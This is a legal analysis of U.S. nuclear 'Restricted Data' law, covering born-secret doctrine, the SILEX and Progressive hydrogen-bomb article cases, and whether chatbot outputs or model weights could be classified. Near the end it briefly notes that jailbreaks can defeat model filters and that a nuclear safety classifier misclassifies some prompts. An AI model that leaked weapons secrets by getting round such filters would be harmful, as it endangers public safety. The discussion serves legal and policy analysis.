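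Senator McMahon introduced the first draft of the Atomic Energy Act in December 1945. It would have left basic scientific information free and restricted only related technical information, but Congress found the line between the two too hard to draw. Members already doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 gave enough protection when news broke early in 1946 of Soviet spying on atomic work in the United States and Canada. The Act that became law on August 1, 1946 controlled nearly all atomic energy information and left it to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, to release whatever it judged safe.

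Quist explains "born classified", also called "born secret", as an assumption that a new discovery might be important enough to need control immediately. The phrase "born classified" is not in the Act, which never expressly calls Restricted Data "classified". Lawyers infer that status from the Act's provisions on declassifying it.

### The 1954 changes and Formerly Restricted Data

Congress replaced the Act in 1954 because American companies wanted to build power reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. It made only small changes to the definition of Restricted Data, such as adding "design" to the part about weapons.

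The test for releasing information changed more. The 1946 Act let the Commission publish data only if publication would not "adversely affect" the common defense and security. Since 1954, publication has had to pose no "undue risk" instead. The old test was hard to meet because almost any fact about reactors might help an enemy slightly. Under the new one, officials can accept a small risk for the sake of science or industry. In 1955 the Commission also began issuing permits that gave companies access to Restricted Data for civilian work.

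The 1954 Act created another category, which officials later named Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information is still classified. The Energy and Defense departments move data into this category when they agree that it relates primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons and that ordinary defense secrecy can protect it. Military personnel can then use the data without the special clearance that Restricted Data requires.

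Some of it is about design as well as use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* quotes Andrew Weston-Dawkes, of the Energy Department's Office of Classification, as saying in 2010 that the category included "some of the most sensitive design information", such as arming and fuzing. In 2011 Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress for the power to move such information back into Restricted Data, which Congress granted in 2013.

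### How data leaves the category

The Energy Department now holds the Commission's powers over this information. Section 2162 of the U.S. Code requires it to review Restricted Data continuously and declassify whatever it can publish without undue risk. For data on the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree to declassification, and the President decides if the two departments disagree. A decision can cover a single fact. One form, headed *Declassification Determination*, covers only the lubricating oil used with a particular gas centrifuge (a machine for enriching uranium).

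The Department of Energy sets out its procedure in Part 1045 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Officials start from presumptions about which information is secret:

| Subject | Presumed Restricted Data | Presumed unclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Detailed designs, including those of retired weapons | Generic effects of nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear materials | Details of the critical steps in producing them | General descriptions of production processes |
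| Properties of materials | Behaviour under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if useful mainly for weapons | Ordinary properties of uranium and plutonium and most of their alloys and compounds |
| Reactors | Features found only in military reactors | Civilian power reactors |

The director of the Office of Classification starts from these presumptions, but before classifying something new must also consider factors such as whether it would help a hostile state or terrorists and whether publishing it would benefit public debate or economic growth. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify the information.

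Quist argues that an earlier version of this procedure did not fit the Act. On his reading, information that meets the definition is already Restricted Data, so officials can only take it out of the category. The current regulations partly meet this objection because they presume that new information within the definition is classified until the director decides. In practice, "born secret" therefore means secret until someone rules otherwise, and the information may stay secret indefinitely if nobody asks for a ruling.

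Part 1045 may not be permanent. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set it to expire on July 13, 2031, unless the department extended it. The department withdrew that rule on July 9 after objections, but an identical proposal was still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If Part 1045 expired, Restricted Data would still exist, because Congress defined it. But the public would lose the rule about significant doubt, and private inventors would lose the requirement that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary personally decide whether to classify their work.

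### Information that is already public

Information about nuclear weapons can be widely available online and still be Restricted Data. Under Part 1045, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify it. If the disclosure is sufficiently authoritative or credible, the department will consider declassifying the information but need not do so.

When officials decide whether to classify something new, they do consider, among other factors, whether it is so widely known, or so obvious to experts, that classifying it would make the system look unreliable. In subjects the department has already declassified, it cannot classify new information that has spread widely in the open literature. These rules guide the department's decisions, so a reader who finds a bomb diagram online cannot use them to conclude that it is no longer secret.

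Combining public facts can also produce Restricted Data. The regulations let officials classify a combination of unclassified facts if the way they fit together reveals something classified, or if selecting and arranging them adds enough value. The ITAR's definition of public domain has no such express rule.

An outsider also cannot check a published claim by asking someone with access to Restricted Data. People with that access must not confirm or expand on the technical accuracy or classification status of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature. An official who corrected a wrong figure in an article would reveal the right one, and if officials denied only the false claims, readers could infer that the others were true.

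This no-comment policy makes sense for protecting secrets, but it leaves authors unsure what is classified. Part 1045 provides a formal route by requiring anyone who has material that potentially contains Restricted Data, and intends to publish it, to have the department review it first. Employees and contractors are used to this as a condition of their jobs. It is less clear how the department could enforce the regulation against an outsider. For breaches other than misclassifying information, the regulation provides only administrative sanctions, and an outsider has no government post or clearance to lose. The Act's criminal offences and the courts' power to issue injunctions are separate from the regulation.

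### Did Congress mean to cover private work?

The Act's wording supports the government's position. Its definition covers "all data" and, unlike the executive order on ordinary secrets, has no ownership condition. Under section 2014, Congress's intent should be read from the words of the definitions. Quist concludes that private individuals can originate Restricted Data. The Act does not forbid them to create it, but forbids them to communicate it to anyone without authorisation. He adds that a person without a clearance might not even be allowed to keep their own work.

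Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), by Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, illustrates how far this goes with a hypothetical citizen who thinks of a weapon design and scribbles it on a napkin. Under the government's reading of the law, officials could claim the right to seize the napkin. Aftergood described control over privately held information as a highly unusual infringement on free speech, one that earlier critics had called unconstitutional.

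Another argument against the government's reading does not depend on the Constitution. In 1946 atomic energy was a government project, and for years afterwards Congress considered it essential for the United States to own all special nuclear material in the country. Very few private people could have produced the data the definition describes. The threat in the news was Soviet agents stealing official secrets. "All data" could therefore be read as all the data in the government's programme, including what its contractors produced, but not the work of a lone inventor. The Act's stated policy of encouraging the "free interchange of ideas and criticism" gives this reading some support.

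The Act's provision on the control of nuclear material applies "whether owned by the Government or others", while its provision on information has no such phrase. The difference is weak evidence that Congress meant to leave privately owned information out of the definition in 1946 or 1954, because Congress only added the phrase in 1964, when it ended the policy of government ownership.

The history behind the law also makes the government's broad reading of "all data" more believable, though it doesn't prove that members of Congress had the lone inventor in mind. Szilard and his colleagues had produced some of the most sensitive nuclear information in the country before the government took control of their field. Members of Congress heard Szilard testify in December 1945 about the secrecy that followed. A law that protected only the government's own data would not have covered the next discovery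 of that kind. Congress also dropped the draft that would have left basic science free.

On balance, the government has the better argument from the text, but the history does not clearly show that Congress considered private inventors. A court might therefore choose the narrower reading if the broader one raised serious First Amendment problems.

The Energy Department still claims authority over privately generated information but has limited how it uses that authority. According to Secrecy News, public interest groups had criticised the whole idea of privately generated Restricted Data. In 1998 the department responded with the rule requiring a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, followed by a notice in the Federal Register that need not reveal any details.

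The rule is in tension with the born secret doctrine. The Secretary's decision could simply recognise that private information was Restricted Data from the start, or it could make the information secret, in which case private information isn't born secret. A scientist who publishes before the Secretary decides would rely on the second interpretation, while a prosecutor would probably rely on the Act and argue that a regulation cannot narrow it.

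### SILEX and the other private cases

The department first used the 1998 rule on SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing it since 1992, and in 1996 the American company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) announced that the Secretary had classified "certain elements" of the process but did not identify them.

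SILEX is a clear use of the power but a poor test of it, because the owners reportedly did not resist. An official told Secrecy News that the process had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest the decision. Companies in this business have good reasons to cooperate, since they need the government's permission to build a plant and secrecy keeps competitors away. Classification did not end the project. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a plant in North Carolina using the process, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declassification Proceeds Methodically at Energy Department*.

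The Federation of American Scientists at first called SILEX the only case of its kind, then corrected itself after hearing from officials. Weston-Dawkes recalled at least one other, involving "an AVLIS-like technology". AVLIS, or atomic vapor laser isotope separation, is another laser enrichment method. He was speaking offhand, and the published account does not identify the inventor, the date or what the department classified. Bryan Siebert, a former head of the same office, remembered that in the early 1970s officials had also considered some laser fusion technology belonging to KMS Fusion, a private company, to be classified. These recollections suggest that SILEX was not unique, but they are much weaker evidence than a formal decision.

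More often, people have complied when the government asked. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, and they did. Both cases had a government connection, since Bethe had worked at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, and the companies held permits for access to Restricted Data. In 1972 the Commission went further and published a notice instructing "any person" working on isotope separation to report once they had demonstrated a process, so that the Commission could advise them on classification.

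Quist knew of only one case in which the government had sued a private party that refused to comply, and it led to the 1979 injunction against *The Progressive* magazine. Before that, officials made the demands they believed they could make, and companies and editors usually agreed, so the earlier history does not show that the government could have forced them.

John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, became famous for a 1976 paper that outlined an atomic bomb using public sources. There is little evidence that the government made the paper secret, though people often cite it as an example of private work that was classified. Quist does not include it in his account of disputes over private work, and neither of the officials quoted by the Federation of American Scientists mentioned it. The lack of a Federal Register notice doesn't settle the question, because the department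 did not have to publish one until 1998. The paper is better evidence of what a student could assemble from open sources than of how the government has used its classification power.

The case also differs from SILEX, which was a new process, because a student who designs a simple bomb may be rediscovering something the government already keeps secret. Part 1045 does not settle whether the student's design would then need a new classification decision. Because the regulation treats information as separate from any document, the department could argue that the facts were already classified and that no new decision was needed. The student could reply that the work was privately generated, which is the situation the Secretary's written decision is meant for.

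### Part 810 and help for foreign nuclear programmes

Most civilian nuclear technology is not Restricted Data, but Americans still cannot share all of it freely with foreigners. Part 810 of title 10 is the Energy Department's export rule for nuclear technology and assistance. The department's *Assistance to foreign atomic energy activities* explains that the rule is based on a section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires U.S. persons to get the Secretary's authorisation before they "directly or indirectly" take part in producing special nuclear material abroad. The word "indirectly" matters because much of this help is advice, which an engineer can give to a foreign reactor project without shipping anything.

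The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015) was the first comprehensive update of these rules since 1986. Under the revised rules, the Secretary authorises some transfers in advance, such as sending ordinary civilian reactor technology to listed countries. Exporters need specific permission for other destinations and for more sensitive technology, including enrichment.

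Part 810 is closer to the EAR than to the rules on Restricted Data in how it treats public information. It does not apply to publicly available information or technology, or to the results of fundamental research. An American engineer can therefore send a foreign colleague a published textbook on reactor design without permission, but may need permission to give unpublished advice on that colleague's reactor.

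Sharing Restricted Data can be illegal even when the exclusion applies. Part 810 covers unclassified assistance, so a person who copies a secret enrichment detail from a public website and sends it abroad may not need Part 810 authorisation but could still breach the Atomic Energy Act.

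## What did United States v. Progressive decide?

In *United States v. Progressive*, a federal judge in March 1979 temporarily barred a magazine from printing parts of an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The author had no security clearance and said he had relied on interviews and public sources. The judge found that the article probably contained Restricted Data and that the danger was serious enough to justify a prior restraint, which is a government order or rule that stops speech before it is made. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

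### How Howard Morland wrote the article

*The Progressive* was a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer, to research government secrecy. Morland had served in the air force and taken only a few science courses at university. According to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), he spent six months reading, interviewing Department of Energy officials, studying the *Congressional Record*, and visiting weapons plants and museums. The department itself arranged his visits to government facilities and contractors.

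*Born Secret* is by four scientists who worked at Argonne National Laboratory, a government-funded lab that does not design weapons. They had commented on a draft of Morland's article and later gave evidence against the injunction, so their account is well informed but not neutral.

Morland called his method "a process of elimination". He constantly asked knowledgeable people whether his diagrams were accurate, and used their answers to rule out wrong ideas. He wrote that people who make weapons enjoy talking about their work and learn to do it without using classified words. Their answers gave him more to go on than a reader in a public library would have.

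He argued that secrecy shut the American public out of decisions about nuclear weapons while failing to stop other governments from learning how to build them. He thought the article would be valuable only if it described the bomb accurately.

### From a fact-check to an injunction

A graduate student who had received a draft for review passed it to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens urged the editors not to print it, and when they refused, he gave it to the Department of Energy. The editors then sent the department a copy themselves. According to Judge Robert Warren's findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), it arrived on February 27, 1979, with a letter asking officials to verify its technical accuracy.

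Officials telephoned the magazine on March 1 and visited the next day. They told the editors that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would break the law and help other countries develop hydrogen bombs. They offered to help rewrite the secret portions, which the government later put at about 20 per cent of the text. The magazine's lawyer replied on March 7 that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order, and the government sued on March 8.

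The local judge, James Doyle, disqualified himself, and Warren took the case in Milwaukee. On March 9 he heard lawyers for both sides and issued a temporary restraining order. He said in court that he would want to think a long time before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda.

The full hearing took place on March 26. Both sides had filed sworn statements, some of them secret, from scientists and officials, and Warren decided the case on those statements and the lawyers' arguments. He considered appointing his own panel of experts but thought it would only add more conflicting opinions.

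Warren then offered the parties a last chance to settle. Five mediators (two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge) would try to agree on what to cut. The magazine's lawyers and editors unanimously refused, according to a news report from the time, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*. Warren issued a preliminary injunction barring them from publishing the article's Restricted Data until the lawsuit ended. He also ordered the magazine to account for every copy.

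### How Warren reasoned

A judge can grant a preliminary injunction before trial if the party asking for it will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that no later judgment could repair. The judge also weighs the harm to the other side and the public interest. Warren therefore had to decide only whether publication would *probably* break the law.

Warren first considered whether the Atomic Energy Act covered Morland's article, and accepted the department's finding that parts of it were Restricted Data. The government had argued that Morland's own work could be "classified at birth". In briefs quoted in *‘Born Classified’* (Goodale, 1979), its lawyers said Congress wanted to keep sensitive information from getting out before officials could assess it. They said this was unsurprising in a law that made the production of bomb material a government monopoly. Warren applied the definition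 of Restricted Data to the article without discussing what Congress had intended or using the phrase "born secret".

The Atomic Energy Act punishes anyone who "communicates, transmits, or discloses" Restricted Data in the forbidden circumstances, and Warren held that these words include publishing in a magazine. Goodale, an executive of the New York Times Company, had argued the opposite three days before the hearing. He pointed to the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop his company's newspaper and the *Washington Post* from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The trial judge in that case had held that "communicate" in a similar section of the Espionage Act did not mean "publish", partly because other sections of the same law used "publish". Warren did not answer this argument, but he could fairly have replied that the Atomic Energy Act also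 says "discloses", which is a natural word for printing a secret.

Warren then considered the Act's injunction provision, which lets the government ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law. The defence argued that Congress had not meant the provision to authorise prior restraints and that, if it had, the provision was unconstitutionally vague and overbroad. Warren held that the provision applied and was neither vague nor overbroad. The magazine had announced that it would publish, so the act the government feared was clearly imminent.

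The government also had to show that the defendants had "reason to believe" the data would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, swore that he had no such reason and that publication would benefit the country. The government replied that its officials' warnings in early March had given the editors such reason. Warren listed those warnings among his findings and held that the defendants met the standard, but he did not examine what they believed. In Zhang and Henderson's reading, he assumed the required state of mind once the government had shown that the information could do harm. The criticism is fair, though the warnings supported his finding better than his explanation did.

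Warren distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers decision on three grounds. The Vietnam study described events that were three to twenty years old. In his view, the government had offered no convincing reason in 1971 why publication would do more than embarrass it. The "most vital difference" was that a specific statute prohibited the disclosure in this case. He added that he would have granted the injunction even without a statute because the threatened harm was so serious.

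To justify the restraint, Warren relied on *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court accepted that the government might stop publication of troop movements in wartime. He thought technical information about the hydrogen bomb was comparable now that a nuclear war could begin without warning.

The judge did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since any country using it would still need a large industry and skilled scientists. But he feared that it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner by steering its scientists away from dead ends. He noted that physicists in the 1930s had taken about a year to notice a basic oversight in a French team's work on chain reactions. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979, some 26 years after the United States first exploded one.

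Warren also considered what he called the "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could put that right, whereas wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could reverse.

This reasoning is strong when the danger is likely, but Warren had little evidence of how likely it was. Justice Potter Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case required that disclosure "will surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Warren left out "surely" when he restated the test. In several findings he says only that the article *could* speed up another country's work, yet in his last finding of fact he concludes that the damage *will* be direct and immediate. The damage could be terrible, but it is hard to call it immediate when a foreign government would first have to read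 the article, decide to build a hydrogen bomb and carry out a vast engineering programme.

### Can public facts become secret in combination?

The magazine argued that the information was already in the public domain. The government replied that the article included a core of information nobody had published, and that the danger lay in explaining "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". On this view, facts from public sources can become secret when a writer combines them, if the result threatens immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The Act's definition of Restricted Data contains no such condition.

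Warren was sympathetic, reasoning that a writer needs expertise to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, ask the right questions and make the right guesses. He gave the example of G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The photograph was public, but very few people could have done the calculation. The physicist Hans Bethe, whose own article on the hydrogen bomb had been cut by officials in 1950, supported the government. He swore that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in Morland's manuscript, and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programmes knew them.

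Theodore Postol, an Argonne physicist who had never worked on weapons, swore for the defence that any competent physicist could reach Morland's ideas within hours by studying a diagram in a published encyclopedia. The defence lawyers also cited *United States v. Heine*, an Espionage Act case in which Judge Learned Hand wrote that once information is public, "condensing and rearranging it" does not give a foreign country the kind of advantage the law forbids. Goodale objected more broadly that every invention is a combination of known facts. If combining them is enough to create a secret, it is hard to see what original work on atomic energy would not be secret.

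Warren did not have to decide whether a combination of entirely public facts is Restricted Data, though lawyers often discuss the case as if he had. He found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not locate in public sources. In June he specified that three concepts were at issue and that, when he granted the injunction, public sources may have contained two of them but not the third. His ruling therefore depended on at least one idea that he believed was unpublished, and his remarks about the author's skill were additional support.

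The government would have to extend *Progressive* to use it against a compilation of facts that were all already in print. The Department of Energy's current rule on combinations of unclassified facts is a firmer basis for a claim against such a compilation. The *Stagg* ruling on aggregation is little help against that rule, because the case depended on the ITAR's exclusion for public information.

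### How the case collapsed

The government's lawsuit publicly confirmed that Morland was broadly right. Senior officials and the heads of both weapons laboratories filed statements, some of them public, about the article's accuracy and sensitivity. In a memorandum filed in secret, the government admitted that the lawsuit confirmed the disputed information was "essentially correct".

The officials' confirmation mattered because outsiders had not known whether to trust the article. The Argonne scientists had found serious technical errors in Morland's draft and could not tell how closely his diagrams matched a real weapon. They wrote to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation, to complain that officials had breached security by confirming the description. Glenn's committee sent the letter to the Department of Energy for comment, and the department classified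 it. The *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, published the letter anyway.

The government also filed a secret statement from two of its experts, who alleged that Morland must have had considerable guidance from someone with access to classified designs. Morland could not read the statement, but he knew of the allegation and denied it. DeVolpi and colleagues believe the statement strongly influenced Warren. They later examined the government's analysis and found nothing to justify the allegation, and the government never prosecuted anyone over it.

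The most damaging discovery was two weapons reports in the library of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified them by mistake, and the public had been able to read them for several years. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction.

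He refused on June 15, in a second opinion also called *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). He held that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and that an earlier release does not prevent the government from blocking a further one. He cited an appeals court's statement that classified information becomes public only through "official disclosure". The precedent fit poorly because it concerned former officials who had promised to keep secrets. Morland had made no such promise, and officials themselves had put the reports on open shelves.

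The defence had also submitted recent newspaper and magazine articles about the bomb. Warren dismissed these as too speculative, since a reader of an article that mentions many possible ideas cannot tell which ones are correct. That reasoning is sensible for the articles but does not apply to the reports, which were authoritative. Warren conceded that he could not tell whether foreign scientists or intelligence agents had read the reports. If they had, the injunction was keeping nothing from their governments.

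On July 2, 1979, in *Morland v. Sprecher*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to order a faster hearing of the magazine's appeal because the defendants had taken 81 days to file their opening brief and had made no meaningful request for speed until June 15. The Court did not discuss whether the injunction was lawful.

By the appeal hearing in mid-September, the government's lawyers had added a fallback argument that the First Amendment does not protect technical information at all. If the judges had agreed, the government would no longer have needed to prove direct and immediate harm. The *Chicago Tribune* objected that many of the dangers facing the public involve "highly technical disputes". Warren, by contrast, had accepted that the injunction curtailed the defendants' First Amendment rights and had found the danger great enough to justify it. The appeals court never ruled on the new argument.

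A letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, ended the case. Hansen had run a contest for amateur hydrogen bomb designs, to be won by the first person whose entry the Department of Energy classified. He used his reading and the contestants' material to work out his own design, which he described in an 18-page letter to Senator Charles Percy. He wanted to show how much an amateur could deduce, and he asked why the government had not prosecuted prominent insiders who, he said, had revealed secrets. The department classified the letter and obtained an order to stop the *Daily Californian* from printing it, but the *Madison Press Connection* published it in full on September 16, 1979.

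The Justice Department announced the next day that it was dropping its cases against the magazine and the student newspaper, as The Harvard Crimson reported. It said the cases were moot because the letter had already revealed the secret, so a court order could no longer achieve anything. The Progressive ran Morland's article as its cover story that November. The department also considered criminal charges but announced in September 1980 that it would not prosecute.

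Hansen had not seen Morland's article, so his letter is good evidence that a determined amateur could work out much of how a hydrogen bomb works without a clearance. The evidence is imperfect because he wrote the letter after months of publicity about the case and had received a copy of the Argonne scientists' letter.

### What authority is left

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's entire ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) is the word "dismissed". That leaves only the preliminary view of the trial judge, Warren, which no other judge has to follow. He concluded only that publication would "likely" violate the Atomic Energy Act. The case never reached a trial at which the defence could have cross-examined the government's experts.

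Government lawyers can still cite the opinion as persuasive, although it does not bind other courts, and they would have few other rulings to cite. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* counts it among the few American cases in which a court has stopped a publication from printing. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the affair "ended in comedy" but still produced the country's first preliminary injunction against publication in advance. Warren's opinion would give a judge facing an urgent request to suppress weapons information a complete set of reasons for granting it.

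DeVolpi and colleagues argue that Hansen's letter let the government drop the case without damaging its "born secret" interpretation. They are right, but the dismissal also spared the press the risk of an unfavorable ruling. Goodale had advised in 1979 against pushing the case to a final decision because he considered the facts unsympathetic and the courts conservative. Neither side got a ruling on whether Congress may constitutionally make private work secret.

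### Was Warren right?

The best argument for Warren's decision starts with its narrow scope. The government objected to about a fifth of the article, and Morland could have published his criticism of secrecy without the technical passages. Even the Argonne scientists had thought when they read the draft that he could make his points with much less detail. One of them, George Stanford, had privately warned the magazine that publication might prompt research that would not otherwise begin. The Federation of American Scientists also saw no reason for supporters of a nuclear test ban to know how to build the bomb.

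Warren also had to act quickly on a subject in which he was no expert, while Bethe and the Secretaries of State and Defense all warned of serious harm. The experts disagreed, and a printed magazine could not be recalled, so he had good reason to risk wrongly granting an injunction, which he could reverse later.

The strongest objection to Warren's reasoning is that it would justify almost any restraint. The government can nearly always describe a catastrophe that publication might make slightly more likely, and a delay in publishing will nearly always seem minor by comparison. Stewart's standard prevents this by requiring the government to prove that publication will "surely" cause the harm. Warren's findings did not show that. The Argonne scientists pointed out that the article contained none of the measurements a builder would need, and that a country starting from it would have to spend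 billions of dollars. Any country with the money and scientists to do that could probably have worked out Morland's ideas for itself.

Warren was also too quick to say that the public did not need the technical details. Morland was trying to prove that the government's best-known secret was not really secret, and he could not have proved it with a vague description.

Warren's decision in March was understandable on the evidence he had, though it stretched the Supreme Court's test. His refusal to lift the injunction in June is much harder to defend. By then he knew that the government had left documents containing the same concepts on a library shelf for years, yet he continued to bar the magazine from printing those concepts without knowing whether any foreign government was still unaware of them.

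## Could a model's answer, or the model itself, be Restricted Data?

A model's answer can probably be Restricted Data, because the Atomic Energy Act defines that category by subject rather than by author. A model's weights are much harder to fit into the definition, but the government may still be able to stop a developer from publishing weights from which anyone could extract nuclear secrets. No court appears to have ruled on either point.

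### Answers about nuclear weapons

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how one part of a nuclear weapon works and gets a detailed reply. The model may have repeated a leaked secret, combined facts from public sources, calculated the answer from basic physics, or invented it.

In the simplest case, a model repeats leaked Restricted Data. Its answer is also Restricted Data unless the Department of Energy has declassified the information, no matter how many websites have published it.

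Zhang and Henderson are too confident in seeing a "high chance" of liability for communicating Restricted Data if the model combined public facts. They rely on *United States v. Progressive*, but the judge in that case believed that at least one concept in the article was unpublished. The department's rule on combinations of unclassified facts is better support, though officials would still have to decide that this particular combination revealed something secret or added enough value to the separate facts. Any liability would fall on a company or a person, not on the model, and only if the prosecutor proved the required state of mind.

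An answer made entirely of declassified facts may still be restricted. Section 2168 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Energy prohibit the spread of some unclassified information, including declassified weapon designs. The Secretary must first determine that spreading it could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by making the illegal production of nuclear weapons, or the theft or sabotage of nuclear materials, significantly more likely. The prohibition requires a regulation or an order, so this information is not born secret. The power concerns "atomic energy defense programs", so it may not cover a commercial chatbot.

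An answer that the model calculated itself fits the definition of Restricted Data quite easily. The "design" of a weapon includes the research data behind it, and the U.S. Code's *Development and Control of Atomic Energy* (2014) defines research and development to include "theoretical analysis". *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of possible limits on dangerous AI, also concludes that Restricted Data need not come from government research.

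The developer could point to the rule that only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify privately generated information. That rule works for a rare invention such as the SILEX enrichment process, but two officials could not rule on each calculation if a chatbot produced a thousand slightly different ones in a day. The department would probably reserve the formal decision for results that are new to the government.

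It is less clear whether the law covers false answers. Under export law, a developer can argue that nobody "requires" a wrong measurement to build anything. The Atomic Energy Act has no such test, and "all data concerning" the design of weapons could literally include a wrong number. But an invented design reveals nothing about a real weapon, so it would be odd to keep it secret for national security. It is more sensible to read the Act as covering an answer that contains a correct secret, but not one that is wholly invented. A court enjoined publication of Morland's draft even though it contained serious technical errors.

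The developer often can't tell whether an answer is accurate. A model's wrong figures are worded as confidently as its right ones, and officials with access to the secrets must not comment on accuracy. A false answer can also be relevant to a prosecution, because the offence of communicating Restricted Data includes attempts. Someone who tried to pass a foreign government what they believed was a bomb secret might be guilty even if the chatbot's answer was false.

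### Who communicates when a model replies?

Section 2274 of the U.S. Code applies to "whoever" has possession of, access to or control over information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data and communicates, transmits or discloses it to "any individual or person". The Act's definition of a person includes corporations, institutions, governments, any "other entity" and the "agent" of any of these.

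The argument that those last words cover a model, even one sold as an "AI agent", is weak. Everything else in the list is a human being or an organisation that can own property and answer to a court, and an agent in the legal sense acts for someone who can be legally bound by its acts. Calling the model a person would also achieve nothing, because a court cannot fine or imprison it.

The company running a closed model is the more plausible communicator. Its server holds the text before sending it, so the company has control over the information even if no employee has read it. "Transmits" describes what a server does well, though "communicates" may suggest a speaker who knows what they are telling someone. A company that did not know what its model was writing would do better to rely on the Act's intent requirements than on a narrow reading of these verbs.

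| What happens | Who may have communicated a secret |
|---|---|
| A closed model gives a secret detail to a user | The company running the model, to the user |
| A weapons scientist pastes a secret detail into a commercial chatbot | The scientist, to the company |
| A user gets a secret detail from an open model on their own laptop | Probably nobody at that moment, because software is not a person |
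| The user posts that detail on a forum | The user, to the forum's readers |

The user has fewer duties than the company. Under the U.S. Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data*, acquiring this information is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. The lower standard, "reason to believe" that the data will be used in those ways, applies to communicating it, not to receiving it. Zhang and Henderson conflate the two standards. A curious student who reads a secret on a chatbot's screen has therefore committed no offence under the receipt section. That section, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, also covers attempts, so a spy who questions the chatbot for a foreign government may have committed an offence even if the model refuses to answer.

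Once the student has the answer, sending it to a friend could be an offence if the student had reason to believe that harm would follow. If the answer may contain Restricted Data, the student should submit it to the Department of Energy for review under the department's classification rules, Part 1045, before publishing it. The Act's section on reporting inventions related to atomic weapons might also apply to someone who used a model to devise something new.

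AI companies with government contracts face an additional offence. Section 2277 of the U.S. Code applies to current and former contractors of any federal agency and to their employees. They commit an offence if they knowingly communicate Restricted Data to an unauthorised person and know, or have reason to believe, that the data is restricted and the recipient is unauthorised. The prosecutor does not have to prove intent to harm, but the only penalty is a fine of up to $12,500. The contract need not involve nuclear weapons, so a developer that sells a chatbot to a federal agency appears to be covered.

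It would be hard to show that such a company "knowingly" communicated an automated reply that nobody had read. An employee who found a secret in a model's test results and forwarded it to a colleague who had no clearance would be at much greater legal risk.

### Could the weights themselves be secret?

Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open model might be "born secret" if its weights contain nuclear information that the public can retrieve. The model, or perhaps only the weights "attributable to" that information, would then be secret from the moment training encoded it. If a developer can prevent a closed model from communicating the secrets, perhaps only the outputs would be secret. They worry mainly about open models, because a release is irreversible.

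Some of the wording in section 2274 helps their argument, because the offence covers passing on a "plan, model, instrument, appliance, note, or information involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. The drafters must have meant a physical model, but a file of weights could be information that incorporates Restricted Data. In that case, the government might not have to prove that the weights themselves are Restricted Data.

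The distinction between open and closed models is the weakest part of the proposal. Under the Act, the status of information depends on its subject and on whether the government has declassified it, not on how securely it is stored. If a model's weights are Restricted Data on a public website, they should also be Restricted Data on the developer's server, where engineers without clearances work with them every day.

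A status that depended on filters would also be unstable, because a closed model would become secret when somebody discovered a jailbreak and stop being secret when the company fixed it. Even good filters make mistakes. CDO Magazine reported that a nuclear classifier Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories was 96 per cent accurate on 300 synthetic prompts, which means it misclassified about a dozen.

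A filter is more naturally relevant to the communication element of the offence, because it may stop the company from communicating what the weights contain, even though it does not change their contents.

Treating a model's weights as secret also assumes that officials could find the nuclear information in them. Apart from memorised passages, the weights are closer to a set of dispositions than to a collection of documents. The weights that help a model explain a weapon also help it with chemistry homework and English grammar, so nobody can simply delete the classified part, as officials could offer to do with about a fifth of Morland's article.

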